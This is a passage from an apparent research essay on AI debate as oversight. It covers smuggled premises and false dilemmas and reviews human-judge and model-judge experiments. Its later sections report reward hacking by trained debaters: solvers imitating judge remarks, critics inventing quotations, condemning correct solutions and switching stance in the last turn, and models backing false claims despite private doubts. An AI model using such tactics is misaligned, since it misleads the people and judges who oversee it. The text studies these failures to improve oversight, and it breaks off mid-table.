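B usually objects after A has spoken, so the director has to discard a premise she has already begun to use. People are bad at this, and psychologists call the result the continued influence effect. In the classic experiment, people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet held cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Most readers could recall the correction when asked, but they still used the paint and gas to explain things like the thick smoke.

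It made little difference whether the correction came immediately or several messages later. Readers relied far less on the closet when they also learned that investigators had found materials for arson, presumably because they now had another explanation for the fire.

B should therefore do more than deny that a warning reached the night shift. A denial alone would leave the link between the alert and the outage unexplained, and the director could easily explain it by assuming that an operator was careless. If B says that the alert went to a mailbox the operators couldn't open while a worn-out storage unit was failing, the director can explain what happened that night without that assumption.

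Some philosophers worry that a block can backfire by drawing attention to the idea it rejects. Caponetto and Cepollaro discuss this worry about stereotypes, since people more readily believe associations that come easily to mind. Lepoutre's *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?* (2019) considers the related problem that some conversational norms are easier to introduce than to reverse. One proposed remedy is to assert the truth without repeating the falsehood.

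That wouldn't be enough in a debate, because the director also needs to know which premise to drop. Later experiments on corrections have mostly not found the feared backfire, so B can probably name the premise safely. B should name it once and use the rest of its words to describe what happened.

Jury trials raise the same difficulty when a judge tells jurors to disregard something they have heard. In experiments with mock jurors, evidence the judge has excluded still tends to affect verdicts, though less so if the judge explains why it was excluded. Which reason the judge gives also matters. In one experiment, mock jurors learned of a murder defendant's confession, recorded through a phone tap. The confession still swayed them when the judge excluded it because the police had recorded it illegally, but they largely ignored it when the judge excluded it because the recording was barely intelligible.

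These jurors seem to have been trying to reach the right verdict, and an illegal recording of a genuine confession is still good evidence of guilt. The director also wants to reach the right conclusion. She learns from the objection "That's a loaded question" that A has broken a rule, but she may still privately think that the operators ignored the alert. The delivery record gives her a reason to change her mind.

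The mock-jury research also found that jurors tend to give evidence extra weight when one side contests it and the judge admits it. So if the director rejects B's objection, A's premise may end up stronger than if B had said nothing.

### Stopping the question before the answer

Courts can also intervene earlier. Suppose a lawyer asks a witness, "Why did you ignore the warning?" when nobody has given evidence of a warning. The opposing lawyer can object that the question "assumes facts not in evidence", and the witness waits while the judge rules. If the judge sustains the objection, the first lawyer has to drop the question or establish the premise, for example by asking whether the witness received a warning.

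This spares the witness from choosing between a damaging answer and one that looks evasive. It also makes the judge's task manageable, because she only has to decide whether anyone has given evidence of a warning yet. The director could check this in the transcript.

Sometimes the judge allows the question on the lawyer's promise to supply the evidence later. If the lawyer never does, the judge can strike the answer, but then the jurors have to disregard something they have already heard, which is often hard to do.

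Even when a lawyer objects promptly, the jury has already heard the question. Judges tell jurors that lawyers' questions are not evidence, but the people who "remembered" Loftus's barn had learned of it only from a question. The problem is worse in AI debate because the director is both judge and jury, so she has to read A's premise to rule on it.

The freedom to contest premises, which protects B from a loaded question, would also let A evade a fair question. *I think that's not an assumption you ought to make* (2006) analyses testimony by Michael Harris, the premier of Ontario, at a 2001 inquiry into seven deaths from contaminated water in a small town. Lawyers asked him restrictive questions, but nobody made him answer "yes" or "no", and he often took control of the topic. The article concludes that a cross-examiner's power depends on being able to compel straightforward answers as well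 as on asking restrictive questions.

### False alarms

A dishonest debater can call a good argument a "loaded question" or a "false dilemma". Ignoring such objections lets smuggled premises through, but rewarding all of them makes a judge just as easy to exploit.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose that one in five of the questions in a debate smuggles in a premise, so the odds that any particular question does are 1 to 4. Let *h* be the chance that the opponent objects to a question that smuggles one in, and *f* the chance that it objects to a fair question. After an objection, the odds become

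(1/4) × (*h*/*f*)

If *h* is 90% and *f* is 10%, the odds rise to 9 to 4, and the objection is sound about 69% of the time. If the director rewards every objection and the debaters learn in training to object to everything, both *h* and *f* reach 100%, the odds return to 1 to 4, and she learns nothing from an objection.

The judge needs to ask for something that a debater with a sound objection can supply more easily than one without. For example, B can support an objection to "Why did they ignore the alert?" by producing the delivery record. If B then asks, "Why does this show no delivery to the night shift?", A can object to that question too, but would find the objection harder to support.

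| What the director asks the objector | B's answer | A's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which premise do you dispute? | That the operators saw the alert | That the record shows no delivery to them |
| Has anyone granted it or given evidence for it? | No | Yes, the record is in front of her |
| What reason is there to doubt it? | The alert went to another mailbox | None |

A judge can settle both cases with the transcript and one document. The judge's task is harder if A objects instead that B's question assumes the record is complete. That is a real premise, and B hasn't argued for it. B might respond by showing that the record includes every other message the monitoring program sent that week, but A could then ask how anyone knows what the program sent. Because every argument rests on something nobody has argued for, a debater with no better reply can keep asking for more proof.

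It seems better for the director to treat a request for support differently from an accusation that A misled her. Anyone may ask A to support a premise. The request earns no credit by itself, but A's case is weaker if A can't answer it. Before the director penalizes A for misleading her, B should have to show that A presented the premise as settled when it wasn't. If the director instead refused to hear any objection without a specific reason for doubt, she would sometimes silence an honest debater, who may see that A has shown no evidence that the alert was delivered but not know where it went.

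When a debater alleges a false dilemma, the missing option also has to be likely enough to matter. A's choice between the update and the operators leaves out both a failed storage unit and a cosmic ray striking the server, but the director should not change her mind because of the cosmic ray, which is very unlikely.

Penalties for bad objections help only if the director can already tell bad objections from good ones. Suppose an objection raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points when the director accepts it and lowers it by 5 when she rejects it. If she accepts 80% of sound objections and 20% of spurious ones, a sound objection raises the debater's chance by 7 points on average and a spurious one lowers it by 2. If she accepts half of each kind, both raise it by 2.5 points on average, and any penalty large enough to stop A from raising spurious objections would stop B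 from raising sound ones too.

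## Experiments with human judges in AI debates

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who answered questionnaires or rated short arguments. A few researchers have had people read a debate between two AI systems and decide which is right, which is closer to the hospital director's position. Their answers were mostly more accurate after the debate than before it. But in the experiment that comes closest to testing smuggled premises, debaters also won votes with fallacies and other rhetorical techniques, whether or not they were right.

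### What an opponent adds

Early results depended on what the debaters could show the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates in 2022 failed to help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested the same setup with AI debaters. Its human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

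Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Participants gave an initial answer, took part in three rounds with either two AI debaters or a single consultant, during which they could ask questions, and then answered again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

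Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and picked again. The table compares the 80 people in the consultancy group with the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question. From Rahman and colleagues' study, it includes only the participants with mainstream views, whose results differed most between the two conditions.

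| Experiment | Condition | Right before | Right after | Went from right to wrong | Went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |

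In both experiments, debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of wrong answers, but far fewer people abandoned a right answer after a debate than after a consultancy. An opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping people from being misled by a persuasive speaker who was wrong.

Both results are weaker than they first look. Carro and colleagues' debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Rahman and colleagues' sceptical participants improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with consultancy, and the difference in their final accuracy was not statistically significant.

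Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models identify the persuasion strategies in each transcript. Both models found debaters presenting conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, but pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%, depending on the model. Debate can therefore help people even when debaters rarely point out flaws in each other's reasoning, as debater B has to do in the hospital case. B could probably win many debates by presenting good evidence about the storage unit, without mentioning that A assumed the alert had arrived.

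### When both sides argue about the premise

Many of Carro and colleagues' questions contain a smuggled premise, although they didn't set out to study these. They wrote each pair of statements so that the true one fits a true belief about the general topic and the false one fits a false belief. In one pair, for example, the true statement is that the consulting firm McKinsey predicted there would be between 2,000 and 5,000 operational quantum computers by 2030, and the false one is that it predicted the first would be developed by then. The false statement presupposes that none exists yet.

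They also told the debaters to argue in line with the general belief behind their statement, which made these premises explicit. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the honest debater had to defend the statement that a ban on supersonic passenger flights constrained "the existing market". The dishonest debater, who was arguing for the wrong side, objected to the presupposition that this market existed, replying that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The honest debater had already supported the premise by pointing out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976.

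That evidence was weaker than it looked, because the honest debater dated the ban to 1973, three years before Concorde's first commercial flights. By its own dates, there was not yet a market in supersonic travel to constrain. The dishonest debater could have asked about this, but instead denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. A judge who knew about Concorde could reject that denial without noticing the problem with the word "existing".

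If debate corrects the belief behind a false statement, people should do better on other questions that depend on that belief. Carro and colleagues tested this by having another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second afterwards. This was nearly the same as when people answered the question they had read about, but it was not significantly better than guessing.

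The gain in accuracy suggests that people can often sort out a disputed premise when both sides argue about it. It doesn't show how well they would have done if no one had challenged the premise. The consultancy group doesn't show this either, because those people didn't see the opponent's evidence or its objections.

### Fallacies in detective stories

Liu and colleagues deliberately added fallacies to debates. They took four short detective stories, each with a known culprit, and had one AI debater accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. The thief is a guest, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent the carpet. One debater accuses her, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose coat has unusually large pockets.

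Each debate had six speeches. The debaters took turns describing the facts, then making their accusations, then rebutting each other. They could interpret the facts differently but could not invent any. The 369 participants each read one debate without seeing the original story and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. They earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

Liu and colleagues wrote one plain version of each debate and 16 altered versions, for a total of 68. In an altered version, one side's accusation and rebuttal used one of four techniques:

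- **Anchoring:** returning repeatedly to a fact from the opening as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Jargon:** describing ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
- **Verbosity:** making a longer case with an additional supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** reasoning in one of seven faulty ways, including the false dilemma, begging the question and the straw man.

The altered side was right in half of these versions, so a judge who considered only the evidence would have had no reason to favour it.

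The instructions for writing the fallacies included courtroom examples. The example of a false dilemma was an argument that the defendant must have been at the scene exactly as a witness said, because otherwise the witness made up the entire encounter, and the witness had no reason to do that. This leaves out the possibility that the witness was mistaken. The example of begging the question was that the defendant meant to mislead the police because his explanation was dishonest. Calling the explanation dishonest already assumes that he meant to mislead, much as "the operators' negligence" assumes that the operators were at fault.

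### How far the verdicts moved

The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Side A is whichever side spoke first.

| Side using a technique | Participants | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A did 17.2 points better when it used a technique than when its opponent did. The shift of 8.6 points is half that gap, because the calculation assumes a technique helps either side equally. But side A did best when neither side used one. Only 72 people read such a debate, so this result may be partly chance. It may also mean the techniques mainly helped the second speaker.

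The verbose side also gave an extra reason with supporting facts, which a judge might sensibly give some weight, so the overall shift isn't purely due to wording. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points.

The estimate for fallacies was 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. When Liu and colleagues analysed the four techniques separately, they found no statistically significant effect for any of them and no evidence that one worked better than another.

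Only 76 people read a debate containing a fallacy, and detecting a 7-point shift reliably would take roughly 360, about as many as took part in the whole experiment. Liu and colleagues didn't estimate the effect of false dilemmas or begging the question separately. If they spread the seven fallacies evenly over the 16 debates, about eleven people read a debate with each kind.

### Who noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants rated how noticeable any biased debating was. Liu and colleagues defined this as features of style or reasoning that might influence a judge, rather than simply arguing for one side. Of those who read an altered debate, 55% reported noticing some bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. This gives a *d′* of about 0.17, barely better than guessing.

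Readers found it harder to name the source of the bias. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate picked out the side that had used a technique, and 11% identified the technique. Of the 76 who read a debate with fallacies, 18 correctly named the side that used them, and six recognised a reasoning shortcut as the problem.

Participants who correctly identified the biased side chose it as the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid putting participants on their guard, so those who had already decided against a side may have found it easier to call it biased. The gap therefore doesn't establish that noticing a technique protects people from it.

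These people were not more accurate either. They were right 52% of the time, and the others were right 51% of the time. The side using the technique was right in half of the debates, so penalizing that side would have caused wrong verdicts about as often as it prevented them.

People who said they were familiar with the technique used in their debate were just as likely as other people to side with the debater who used it. Those who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. The tasks were too different to say whether the rhetorical techniques explain the difference, but a developer shouldn't assume that confident verdicts are reliable.

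### An advantage for the first speaker

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the techniques. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Participants also chose the side using a technique 67% of the time when it spoke first, and 50% when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to speaking order, but their design can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the story. The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in those about a briefcase and a stolen trophy. Perhaps the second two mysteries were harder to solve from the debates. Showing each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, would have avoided the problem.

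If the advantage is real, it matters for smuggled premises, because whoever speaks first has the first chance to describe the dispute.

### Nobody answered the fallacies

When Liu and colleagues added a technique to one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged. They also told the AI system writing the speeches to respond to a fixed summary of the opponent's claim and ignore the opponent's words. Because no debater saw its opponent use a false dilemma, none could point it out.

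Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judgements even when the opposing side has a chance to respond. Their experiment doesn't quite support this, because the opposing side spoke but could not respond to the presentation. In the hospital case, this would be like B giving a prepared speech about the storage unit while A kept insisting that the cause was either the update or the operators. The experiment tests what happens when the opponent fails to notice the problem, but not whether an objection would have helped.

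Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the technique and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selection probably made the fallacies more persuasive than typical ones. But training also selects for winning arguments and can try far more versions, so a trained debater might be even more persuasive. Liu and colleagues didn't train any debaters, so their experiment doesn't show how often such techniques would emerge on their own.

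The experiment also limited how false dilemmas could mislead the participants, because they knew that one of the two sides was accusing the real culprit. If the evidence cleared Colonel Barrow, they could correctly conclude that Fiona was guilty, even though the original story has five suspects. A false dilemma could mislead them only about something else, such as how the thief hid the necklace. But when A tells the hospital's director that there were two possible causes, she has no guarantee that either is the real one.

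Liu and colleagues also left out some of the most useful ways to smuggle in a premise. Their seven fallacies didn't include the loaded question, and they didn't separately test presuppositions such as "the warning they received". These are often less conspicuous than a circular argument, so people may notice them even less often.

### Why average accuracy can hide the problem

The two sets of results are compatible, because debate can give people useful evidence and still leave them open to persuasion by other means. Average accuracy can hide this persuasion. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants were right in 51.4% of the plain debates and 51.5% of the altered ones, even though the techniques moved some verdicts towards the truth and others away from it. These shifts cancelled out because each side used the techniques equally often.

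This balance might not last in training, because a debater with good evidence may have little need for persuasive tricks that one defending a wrong answer has few alternatives to. Suppose that people judge correctly 58% of the time when both debaters argue plainly, and that a trick raises its user's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy would be about 67% if only the honest debater used it, and about 49% if only the dishonest one did.

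If both debaters used the technique, its effects might cancel out, but both would be spending some of their limited words on it instead of on evidence. Neither would have a reason to stop, because each would gain by using it whatever the other did.

Relying on good evidence doesn't necessarily protect a judge from these techniques. Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the rest. In the necklace story, those who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, compared with 4 of 16 for the others. Yet in the altered debates, people who relied on physical evidence still chose the side using a technique 69% of the time, no better than the 67% for people who relied on who had the opportunity to commit the crime.

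Judges who based their verdicts on inconsistencies sided with the technique least often, in two of eight cases. Looking for inconsistencies is close to what a judge must do to find a smuggled premise, so this result would be encouraging if the sample were larger.

### Judges who already accept the premise

A debater doesn't need to smuggle in a premise that the judge already believes. If the director judging the debate thinks that night-shift workers are careless, debater A can leave this unstated and rely on her to assume it.

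Among Carro and colleagues' participants who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after they read a debate. Accuracy rose less, from 62% to 70%, among those who began with a true belief. More than half of the first group still answered incorrectly, even though one side of the debate had argued against their false belief.

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, an AI consultant argued for an answer without an opponent. When it argued for a wrong answer that the participant already held, only 19% of participants changed to the right one. When it argued against a right answer that the participant held, about half gave it up. Stubbornness alone therefore doesn't explain why so few participants corrected a mistaken belief that the AI had endorsed.

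Recchia and colleagues gave people a better chance to find the errors themselves. They showed 106 freelancers an AI model's answers to questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and told them the answers were usually but not always correct. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong.

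A common explanation from participants was that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Similarly, a presupposition enters the common ground when nobody objects. But failing to find an error is weak evidence that there is none when the searcher doesn't know where to look. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model, but they were no more accurate. Experts reviewed the lists that accompanied the model's wrong answers and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

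An opponent could direct the search to the weak point, but Recchia and colleagues didn't test a full debate. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, they gave some participants one argument for each answer before a conversation with an AI model. These participants got 73% of the questions right, and those without the arguments got 69%. The model got 75% right on its own, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer.

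### The missing comparison

Liu and colleagues tested fallacies that no opponent answered, while Carro and colleagues tested disputed premises that the debaters argued over openly. There appears to be no published experiment in which people judge the same framing both with and without an opponent's objection, so nobody has measured how much an objection reduces a framing's influence.

The closest existing control is double consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues describe as similar to showing the judge an argument for each answer. The researchers who introduced it in 2024 found it the strongest baseline they tried. Comparing it with debate can show what human judges gain when the two sides reply to each other. But a reply can contain new evidence, a correction or an objection to the framing, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

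A direct test would need four versions of the same debate. A could say either that the update and the operators were the only possible causes, or that they were two causes worth considering. B could use its next fifty words either to object that A had left out other causes, or to give more evidence about the storage unit. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| A's wording | Judges blaming the operators after B gives more evidence | Judges blaming the operators after B objects |
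|---|---|---|
| "Two causes worth considering" | 40% | 38% |
| "The only two possible causes" | 52% | 43% |

Here, the false dilemma gains A 12 points when B doesn't object and 5 points when B does, so the objection removes 7 points of its influence. The top row is a check for false alarms, because A's wording there is fair and an objection has no basis. A still loses 2 points when B objects, which gives B an unearned advantage.

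B gets the same number of words in every version so that an objection can't seem to work just by making B's case longer. Keeping the length equal also shows whether objecting was the best use of those words. In the bottom row, objecting was the best use, since more judges blamed the operators when B gave additional evidence instead of objecting.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If each person judged one debate, reliably detecting a 7-point reduction would take about 6,200 people. Researchers could recruit fewer by having each person judge several debates, as Rahman and colleagues did. But people who had seen B expose one false dilemma might start looking for others, so their later judgments would not show how an unsuspecting judge responds.

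## Language models as judges

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so the judge is usually a language model. A model can read faster than the hospital's director and draw on more information about servers, but a debater's wording can still lead it to accept a premise.

### Why developers use model judges

Training on scores, which researchers call reinforcement learning, requires a system to try many responses. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, point out that the judge therefore has to be fast and work at scale. They ran 512 debates for each update to their debaters and about 100 updates in a training run, or about 51,200 debates in total. A person spending ten minutes on each would need about 8,500 hours. Kenton and colleagues needed eight verdicts on every debate.

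People can still influence the verdicts. Wells and colleagues assume that developers would adjust the judge to agree with people on a small set of debates. The director could rule on a few hundred, and a model would learn from her rulings to judge the rest as she would. If she tends to overlook phrases like "the warning they received", the model may learn to overlook them too. This would be a systematic judge error, one that judges make predictably in the same direction, so collecting more verdicts wouldn't average it out.

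Researchers disagree about how capable the judge should be. Kenton and colleagues used a judge weaker than the debaters because they expect developers to supervise each new generation of models with the previous one. Wells and colleagues now think developers may prefer the most capable judge they have. Results for small or older models are therefore most relevant to supervision by the previous generation.

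### Knowing that a premise is false and saying so

A model that fails to object to a false premise may not know that it is false, or may know and answer anyway. To tell these apart, a researcher could give a model the delivery record from the hospital and ask about the alert in different ways:

| Question to the model | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Did the alert reach the night shift?" | The model can't work out the fact. |
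| "Does the question 'Why did they ignore the alert?' assume anything false?" | The model can't find the premise even when told to look. |
| "Why did they ignore the alert?" | The model goes along with a premise that it may know to be false. |

A debate judge faces the situation in the last row, since nobody tells it which sentence to examine. Some researchers directly score whether a model can catch a false premise without being told where to look. Under the scoring instructions in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), an evaluator model is given a question, its false presupposition, the correct information and another model's answer, and decides only whether the answer challenges the presupposition. This is much easier than a debate judge's task, because the evaluator doesn't have to find the premise itself.

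*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how wording affects which claims models challenge. The study turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests. One asked about the claim neutrally. The others expressed a tentative belief in it, took it for granted, asked for an article supporting it, or demanded such an article with evidence. The table gives each model's average over all five wordings, first with reasoning off or at its minimum, then with it on.

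| Model | False claims rejected, little or no reasoning | False claims rejected, reasoning | True claims supported, little or no reasoning | True claims supported, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
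| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Even with reasoning, the models left between 26% and 42% of the false claims unchallenged. With the most demanding wording, the range was 37% to 70%. The claims were the same in every wording, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the whole difference. Some of the difference may come from the models following instructions, because the most demanding wording told them to write in support of the claim, which judges are not asked to do.

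Reasoning also made some models more likely to disagree in general. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's rejection rate for false claims rose by 12.5 percentage points, but its support rate for true claims fell by 7. As a judge, it might catch more of debater A's false premises but also reject more of debater B's true ones.

To see how the errors arose, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, which the user would not normally see, but still supported the claim. In 43%, the reasoning showed the model choosing favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. A model that had doubts could have mentioned them, even if it didn't know the claim was false.

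Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that the models treated agreement as what the user wanted. The pressure to agree may be weaker in a debate, where the debaters argue for opposite verdicts and the judge can't agree with both. It could remain when the premise is in the debate question. If the director asks "why did the operators ignore the alert?", a model that tends to agree with its user may accept that they ignored it.

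These were the models available in December 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. But Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as their judge, a smaller model from the same family as two in the table, so the figures are a reasonable guide to that kind of judge.

### Telling a model to look for false premises

In 2023, researchers built test collections of questions with false or doubtful assumptions, such as CREPE and (QA)², and even models trained for the task had trouble with them. The usual remedy is to have a model list what a question presupposes and check each item. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that such methods keep improving on questions with false presuppositions but make models worse at answering ordinary questions. The weak point is the fact-checking step, where the model rejects presuppositions merely because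 it can't prove them.

In the hospital debate, a judge with this habit would reject "the warning they received", since the transcript doesn't prove that anyone delivered it. It might also reject B's "the worn-out storage unit", even after B had quoted the maintenance log, if it couldn't confirm that the log was accurate. A judge can avoid this by asking only whether the opponent disputes the premise and whether anyone has supported it.

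Tests of whether models can name fallacies also prompt them to look for fallacies. In MAFALDA, a 2024 benchmark, models label the fallacies in short texts, and a model could do this well yet never point out a fallacy unless asked. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing, with their detective stories, whether fallacies sway a model that isn't looking for them. But they kept only the altered debates that had changed a model's verdict, so their experiment doesn't show how often altering a debate changes the verdict.

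### Training against a model judge

Kenton and colleagues' training runs show what happens when a model learns to win over a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the competition problems by itself, and the solver soon overtook it. The researchers compared three ways of scoring the solver:

| Source of the solver's score | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
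| Judge, after reading a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training on a judge's opinion and training on verified answers. The gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues think the judge's continued reliability matters more. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to whether the answers were right, and the solver's accuracy fell after its peak. Adding a critic greatly delayed both declines.

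They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can make a useless judge look reliable. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves 95% of both correct and incorrect solutions is right 72.5% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.

The solver trained without a critic found crude ways to win. Within the first third of training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic. It also declared problems flawed, and the judge accepted assumptions that the solver had not justified. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

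One of the published transcripts from this condition contains something very like a smuggled premise. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a pile, one at a time over a day, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for the remaining typing.

The solver reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, that letter 9 then arrives on top, and that the secretary works down from there. This gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive halfway through the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order, or be absent because the secretary has already typed it. The right answer adds up these *k* + 2 possibilities over every set of remaining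 letters:

Σ C(7, *k*) × (*k* + 2) = 704, for *k* from 0 to 7

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* letters remain. The judge wrote that the solver "correctly states" when letter 9 arrives. It then described the secretary as typing letter 9 last, although the solver had put it first, and didn't notice that both orders were possible. A critic could have exposed the premise by asking what happens if letter 9 arrives at three o'clock. The solution was also full of remarks imitating an approving judge, so the premise may not have been what won.

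In another transcript, a critic did object to an unsupported assumption. The solver had found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic, who was allowed 100 words, replied that at that value the equation had only one real root, while the problem needed three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and ruled for the critic. This shows that a weak judge can use an objection, but the two transcripts cover different problems, so they don't measure how much an objection helps.

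Critics also objected to the wording of problems, for example that a problem didn't specify real or complex numbers. These objections occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Critics did far better when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. The critics then invented quotations and falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

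The word limit kept critics from winning by writing more, but instructions to be honest made no difference. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned the same hostile style as critics told to attack, because both earned points only when the solver lost.

The researchers also tested whether a critic that recognises an error can convince the judge of it. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too erratic or too hard to sway. B might likewise know that the alert went to another mailbox and still fail to convince a model judge.

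A critic also helps without full training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues had a model write up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and favoured those most likely to convince the judge. This raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed the effect. Ten problems are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

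### Critics that won without finding an error

Wells and colleagues also used competition mathematics, with a small Llama model judging a larger Qwen model that played both the solver and the critic. The solver's accuracy rose during training and ended between the levels they got with consultancy and with verified answers. But in the version with rebuttals, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 updates, mainly because the critic persuaded it to reject more and more correct solutions.

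The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, repetitive language. Some first said a solution appeared correct, then called it incorrect in their final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave critics no reason to be honest and let them speak last. The same behaviour emerged more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

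The researchers attribute the judge's errors to emotive language, but the critiques they quote also seem to rely on a smuggled premise. One says that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". This assumes that the standard applies, much as A did by saying that the operators had skipped "the usual ten-minute inbox check". But the researchers scored solutions by their final answers, and a correct answer doesn't need a complete proof. Nobody has tested whether the judge would have resisted the critique if the solver had asked whose standard it was.

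The solver kept improving even though the judge rejected much of its correct work, presumably because good solutions were still rejected less often than bad ones. A developer who wants only a better solver might tolerate such a critic, but the hospital's director couldn't, because she needs the verdict to be right.

### Judges that adopt a debater's frame

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at how model judges reach their verdicts. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer alone. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. The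 last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
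| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

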